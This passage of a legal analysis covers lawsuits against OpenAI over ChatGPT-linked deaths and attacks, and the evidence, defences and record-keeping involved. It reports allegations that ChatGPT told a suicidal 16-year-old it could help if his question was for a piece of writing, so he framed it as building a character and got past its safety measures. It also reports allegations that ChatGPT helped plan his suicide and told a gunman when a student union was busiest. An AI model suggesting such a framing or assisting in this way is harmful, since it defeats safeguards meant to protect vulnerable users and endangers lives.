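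The case for causation depends partly on what the chatbot told the user. ChatGPT allegedly told the FSU gunman when the student union was busiest, but a student could probably have learned that by observation. In Tumbler Ridge, almost eight months passed between OpenAI's ban on the attacker's account and the attack, so the claimants must show what the police would have done with a referral in June 2025. The results of OpenAI's later referrals to police, if it releases them, would be some of the best evidence of that.

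### Testing the defences

OpenAI says that Adam's own misuse caused or contributed to his death. Its filing, as quoted by PC Gamer, refers to "unforeseeable use", which is the weakest part of the argument. In California, misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and a company that prohibits conversations about self-harm in its terms has evidently foreseen them.

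OpenAI also relies on a term that forbids users to bypass its safety measures, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. The family responds that ChatGPT taught Adam how to do so. It allegedly told him that it could help if his question was for a piece of writing, and he soon said that he was building a character. If the logs confirm that order of events, OpenAI can't easily call this a clever evasion. The family also alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16, which weakens any reliance on the parental consent rule. In addition, California law lets minors cancel most contracts. Misuse is a much better defence against an adult who copies a jailbreak from a forum, like the man with the homemade firework in the earlier example.

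Shared fault reduces damages instead of defeating the claim, and California applies this rule to strict liability as well as negligence. Suppose a jury awards $10 million for the loss of a son's companionship and assigns 60% of the fault to the company, 30% to the son and 10% to someone else. The company would pay $6 million. Jurors would judge a 16-year-old against a reasonably careful person of the same age. A family can also argue that safeguards for suicidal users exist because those users may be unable to protect themselves. Blaming a dead teenager or his relatives may anger the jury.

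According to Particle.news, OpenAI's answer also invokes Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT builds its replies from other people's text and the user's prompts. The best response is that ChatGPT composed the replies, and the law does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create. That seems the better reading, although no appeals court appears to have decided the question for a chatbot. Section 230 might still apply when a chatbot only displays a page it found through a web search.

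A free speech defence has more support. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music sued the singer and his record company. A California appeals court held that the First Amendment protected the songs. But it distinguished a recording for the general public from live interaction with a particular listener, and ChatGPT was answering one teenager's questions about his own plans. California's Supreme Court had already rejected a free speech defence in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), where a driver died after a radio contest led teenagers to race to reach a disc jockey.

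In *Garcia*, brought against Character.AI, the judge was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case. Claimants would be unwise to rely on this ruling, since another court could easily disagree and users have their own right to receive information. Their argument is stronger if they accept that the replies may be speech and argue that the law can still penalise helping a particular person with suicide.

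California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. The law leaves other defences intact, so a company can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen a reply or that the reply made no difference. Adam died before AB 316 took effect, so a court may have to decide whether it applies to his case. The family would lose little if the law didn't apply, because makers are ordinarily responsible for what their products do.

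### How records help and hurt each side

A user's report can prove that a company knew of a danger on a particular date. The woman who says she reported her stalker to OpenAI can point to the date of her report. After she sued, OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government. To show that it responded reasonably before the lawsuit, OpenAI would need records of who read her report, what they checked and why they decided as they did.

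Automated flags are weaker evidence of knowledge because a person may never have seen them. A claimant can still use them to ask why hundreds of flags on one account never reached a person. If OpenAI can show that it reviewed the account in its second check and gave a sensible reason for dismissing the flags, they become evidence that it took care.

An audit helps a company that fixed the faults the auditors found, and hurts one that ignored them. Some companies commission audits through their lawyers to keep the results confidential, but they generally can't then show the jury the favourable parts and withhold the rest.

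Missing logs can hurt either side. The Raines say they learned of ChatGPT's role only by searching Adam's devices after he died. A family without copies of the chats may be unable to prove what the chatbot wrote, but without logs OpenAI couldn't prove its 100 referrals either. If a company loses data it had a duty to preserve, a federal judge can order steps to make up for the loss. If it deleted the data to deprive the other side of evidence, the judge can tell jurors to assume the data was unfavourable to the company. California also allows jurors to draw that conclusion when a party has deliberately destroyed evidence.

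Courts can also override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI's duty to keep new data this way ended that September. In November the magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Such a sample would provide little evidence about one death, but it could show how often the chatbot failed other users in similar conversations.

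Producing chats can also be painful for families. OpenAI filed Adam's transcripts under seal, so the public couldn't read them. In December 2025 it reported that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. A family that accuses a company of taking replies out of context may have to publish much of what a relative wrote in private.

### Fixes made after the injury

OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raines sued. California's evidence rules, like the federal rule described earlier, prevent a claimant from using a later fix to prove negligence. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this restriction doesn't apply to strict liability. The claimant could tell the jury that the maker had switched from aluminium to stronger iron in a vehicle's gearbox after his accident. The court reasoned that a mass producer wouldn't risk many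 more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous to keep such evidence out of one trial.

A judge in *Raine* may therefore have to tell jurors that they can consider the parental controls when deciding whether ChatGPT was defective, but must ignore them when deciding whether OpenAI was careless. Many jurors would find that difficult. Soelberg's estate has less freedom to use such evidence because its case is in federal court, where a stricter rule applies.

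A later fix is useful evidence only if it would have prevented the injury. The Raines call the parental controls superficial and complain that they depend on parents finding and activating them. That criticism may be fair, but it makes it harder for the family to cite the controls as evidence of a safer design. Later versions of the model may be better evidence for them, especially if those versions perform well when OpenAI reruns Adam's conversations.

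### How safety promises become evidence

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Florida's attorney general had sued in June under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices act and common law.

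A deception case avoids much of the difficulty over causation. Under consumer protection laws, the test is generally whether a statement was likely to mislead reasonable people, so a state can win without proving that a better filter would have saved a particular user. The deaths and injuries are evidence that the statement was false. One bad reply wouldn't prove it false, however, because few people take "safe" to mean that a product never fails.

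The more specific a promise is, the easier it is to disprove. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers showed that a promise to alert parents can be tested in an afternoon, whereas a company's statement that it cares about safety is too vague to test. Altman's post of October 14, 2025, which the Raines quote, falls between the two. He wrote that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI reported that its updated model followed the company's guidelines in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide. OpenAI can argue that "mitigate" means "reduce", but a parent might reasonably have taken the post to mean that the danger had passed.

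The eight states also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They quote its admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. Using candid incident reports in lawsuits could discourage companies from publishing them. Courts can limit that effect by treating a company that promptly discloses a weakness more favourably than one that knows of the weakness but advertises its product as safe.

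The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that 45 attorneys general put OpenAI and 11 other companies on notice in August 2025 that they would be accountable if their AI products exposed children to harmful content. Informal remarks can also become evidence. The Decoder reports, for example, that an OpenAI developer described GPT-4o as "insufficiently aligned".

Individuals can also use a company's promises in negligence claims. Tech Justice Law's June 2026 complaint, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI*, includes a claim for negligent undertaking, which means breaching the voluntary duty described earlier. Because reliance matters to such claims, a company should keep a record of what it told users and when.

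### Records to keep for each safeguard

A company can't predict which conversation will lead to a lawsuit, so it has to create most of these records routinely. It can keep records of settings, test results and decisions for years without keeping every ordinary chat that long.

| Safeguard | Records to keep |
|---|---|
| Filters | Dated versions of the policy, model, system prompt and thresholds; test sets and error rates; reasons for rejecting alternatives |
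| Replies to users in crisis | The risk detected, the reply and whether a helpline appeared; test results at different conversation lengths, with memory on and off |
| Account monitoring and review | Scores as they stood at the time; who opened the case and when; what they could see; their decision and reasons; the size of the backlog |
| Referrals and notices to parents or contacts | The criteria in force; who decided; what the company disclosed and when; reasons for not acting; the known result |
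| User and researcher reports | Time of receipt; the original report; who handled it; the action taken; the answer sent; any repeat reports |
| Incident response | The first warning; settings before any change; who ordered containment; whom the company notified; tests of the fix |
| Age checks | The method, result and date, without the ID image; error rates by age group; appeals and their outcomes |
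| Public safety claims | The exact wording and dates; the evidence behind it; who approved it; any later correction |
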